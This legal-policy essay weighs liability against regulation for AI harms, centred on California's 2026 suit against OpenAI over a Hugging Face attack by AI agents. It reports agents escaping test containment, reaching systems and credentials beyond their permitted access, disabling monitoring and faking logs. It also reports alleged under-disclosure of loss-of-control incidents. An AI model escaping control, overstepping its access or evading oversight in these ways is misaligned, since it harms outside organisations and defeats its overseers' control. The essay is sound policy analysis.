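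Public nuisance law traditionally dealt with problems such as polluted rivers and blocked roads. Governments have since tried to extend it, with mixed results. Three paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint in homes. Two years later, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product.

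Most consumer protection claims in California use the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state can win a deception claim by showing that a statement was likely to mislead people, without finding anyone who relied on it. A private claimant must also have lost money or property. LASST argues that it meets this requirement because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing others about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST has a reasonable chance of being allowed to sue.

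LASST argues that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission. It may be harder to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, since the company says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. But LASST claims the company knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

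OpenAI cannot defend itself in California by blaming the agents. Since January 2026, a section of the state's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". A claimant must still prove the other elements of the claim.

### When liability works better than regulation

Courts mostly act after somebody has suffered harm, but a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with safety rules set in advance. He thought that who knows more about the risk and what each system costs to run generally favoured liability, while the possibility that the injurer could not pay for the harm or would escape suit favoured regulation.

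One argument for liability is that a company usually understands its own work better than an official does, so it can choose the cheapest effective precautions. AI developers certainly know more about their models than any regulator. But liability prevents an accident only if the company sees the danger coming, and OpenAI apparently did not notice the attack while it was happening. A regulator that collects incident reports can also compare laboratories. The argument is therefore weaker than usual for catastrophic AI accidents.

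A company's ability to pay for harm it causes matters most when the damages could exceed its total assets. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and its tests have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. Better containment would cost $200 million a year and cut that chance by 90 per cent.

| | Expected loss per year | Saved by better containment |
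|---|---|---|
| Everyone harmed | 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion | $900 million |
| The company, through lawsuits | 1/1,000 × $50 billion = $50 million | $45 million |

The containment is worth much more to the public than the $200 million it costs. But a company that considers only its own money will not spend that much to save $45 million, even if every victim sues and wins. It would need about $222 billion in assets before the threat of lawsuits alone made the containment worthwhile. A regulator could require the containment, since the company can afford it.

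Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged careless developers more, but no insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss. US law requires nuclear operators to buy insurance and share the cost of a large accident, and even that scheme provides only around $16 billion.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe. In the example, the company's limited assets let it ignore $950 million of expected harm a year. If smaller accidents happened once every 20 years, a court could correct for this by awarding $19 billion after each one, which the company could pay. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which experts cannot do reliably. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. After an accident that did $100 million of damage,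 that would usually limit the award to less than $1 billion.

A company may avoid a lawsuit if its victims never find out who harmed them, or if the evidence has disappeared by the time they do. Both could realistically happen with AI agents, which can use stolen passwords and fake their own logs. Victims may also choose not to sue. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, had not acted.

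Liability is cheaper to run than inspection because courts do little until somebody sues, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. This is a good argument for relying on lawsuits to police the many thousands of businesses that use AI in ordinary ways. It is a weak argument for relying on them to police frontier developers, because there are so few. A hundred specialists at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, far less than the $900 million of expected harm that better containment would prevent at the one company in the example.

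Shavell thought society could use regulation and liability together. Regulation can set a minimum, and liability can give companies a reason to do more when they know of a danger that the regulator has missed.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by early September 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. He served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face announced the attack.

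The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on ending public nuisances. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it tested its models and that the testing endangered anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

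The title page does not cite SB 53, and press accounts of the suit do not mention a claim under it. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. But a claim that OpenAI failed to report the attack would have been awkward, because the state's emergency office had told legislators that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold.

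The complaint alleges that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, because it knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of an escape in the preceding weeks. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for.

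The state also points to other incidents involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys. Agents also reached employee records at some of the dozens of organisations that OpenAI has warned about intrusions.

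California's complaint says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both counts use the same definition, the company kept more than 50 incidents from the public. The definitions may differ, however, because a company could count every minor escape internally and publish only those that affected outsiders. No court had ruled on the allegation by early December.

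OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports him saying that the company has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the incidents, including by publishing technical reports and strengthening its safeguards. In the quoted reply, he does not explain the gap between 80 and 27.

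The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also seeks civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, and the surrender of profits from any violations. The complaint's title does not mention damages, so Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own case to recover its losses.

### How a testing duty would have changed the case

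If a statute had banned giving a model internet access during hacking tests run without safeguards, the state would have had to prove only that OpenAI removed the safeguards and that the model could still reach the internet. OpenAI has publicly acknowledged both facts. The trial could then have focused on the penalty and the repairs.

The state has to prove much more for the nuisance claim. According to Xinhua, Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets, which is limited damage for a law about harm to a whole community. The state therefore has to rely heavily on the risk of worse attacks. OpenAI can answer that testing a model's hacking ability helps defenders prepare, and a court has to weigh that benefit in deciding whether the risk was unreasonable. OpenAI can also argue that its new safeguards have already removed the danger. The state can reply that agents inside OpenAI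 were able to disable monitoring even after the July attack, as Boone reports.

To prove deception, the state has to identify particular statements by OpenAI about monitoring or containment and show that they were likely to mislead people. If OpenAI had made no such statements, it could have run the same tests and had the same escape without deceiving anyone. The deception claim therefore doesn't cover careless testing itself, which is left to nuisance law.

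The penalties show the same mismatch. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation against each defendant, so a defendant would have to commit at least 400 violations to owe as much as a single $1 million fine under SB 53. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each of the two defendants would owe at most $200,000.

A court could count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeal court left Johnson & Johnson with penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations. If OpenAI's assurances misled a million Californians and a court counted each person as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant, or $2,500 for each person. A penalty that large would matter to the company, but no developer could have predicted it when deciding how much to spend on containment.

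The court orders may matter more than the money. A judge could require isolated test networks and outside checks, and punish OpenAI for contempt if it disobeyed. But the order would bind only OpenAI, so Anthropic and Meta, whose models also entered other organisations' systems, could carry on as before. OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out is a weak defence, but it is a fair argument for a statute that binds every developer.

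California also has power over OpenAI that it lacks over most rivals. When Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with it that required security commitments, including a committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks. OpenAI needed his approval to restructure, whereas a developer that began as an ordinary company would have had no reason to sign.

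A testing statute would also help private claimants. California courts presume negligence when a defendant has broken a law meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A hacked company could then point to the missing network barrier instead of paying experts to argue about what a careful laboratory would have done.

### The case for relying on general law

General law is already in force. The California Attorney General issued two advisories in 2025 reminding people of their rights and warning businesses that existing state law applies to AI. In *No new acronyms required*, Clearwater, a partner at the law firm Dentons, argues much as the Cato Institute does that existing laws already govern most uses of AI, and he adds privacy and cybersecurity laws to the list. He draws on Judge Frank Easterbrook's warning against inventing a separate body of law for every new technology. His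 argument is convincing for the companies he addresses, which buy and use AI. A bank that deceives borrowers through a chatbot, for example, has still deceived them. The argument is weaker for a developer testing an unreleased model, because there may be no customer, no decision about a person and no promise to break.

General law can also adapt to problems legislators did not foresee. SB 53's definition of an incident left it unclear whether an attack that injured nobody counted, but general-law terms such as "unreasonable" and "deceptive" are broad enough to cover new kinds of conduct. Legislators can also update general law easily, as California did with its short rule against blaming the AI.

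Lawsuits and investigations also produce evidence. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI's dealings with the attorney general's office, after months in which the company had chosen what to publish. The state says its subpoena produced little beyond blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. But a lawsuit lets the state question engineers under oath and ask a judge to punish a refusal to hand over documents, which no voluntary evaluator can do. The process is slow, and parties often settle before the evidence becomes public.

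Many officials can enforce these laws at once, which makes it harder for a company to escape every case. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition that says OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over ChatGPT. Its complaint combines claims of deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that in late September Florida also asked for an order to block the development of models without independent oversight. Such an order would amount to a judge in one state setting up an oversight system that legislatures have not created.

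*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta defended his suit by saying that the law is simple "whether it's a car or a toy". His examples support legislation better than reliance on general law. Car and toy makers face lawsuits, but US law also sets safety standards that their products must meet before sale, and regulators can seek recalls.

### Europe's revised liability rules

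The EU has updated its product liability law for software but abandoned a companion law written for AI. Under the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, software, including AI, is a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

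The directive also makes those things easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may still rebut these presumptions. These rules deal with much of the secrecy that frustrates people harmed by AI.

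The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help claimants with fault-based claims, which the product rules do not cover. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, such as one in the AI Act, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National negligence rules, which differ between the 27 member states, still govern fault-based claims.

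The directive's withdrawal matters most for accidents like the one at Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim compensation under the revised product rules, and an unreleased model that escapes from a test has not reached the market. Businesses could also have used the directive, although its rules on evidence were strongest for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model under test might not have qualified as one.
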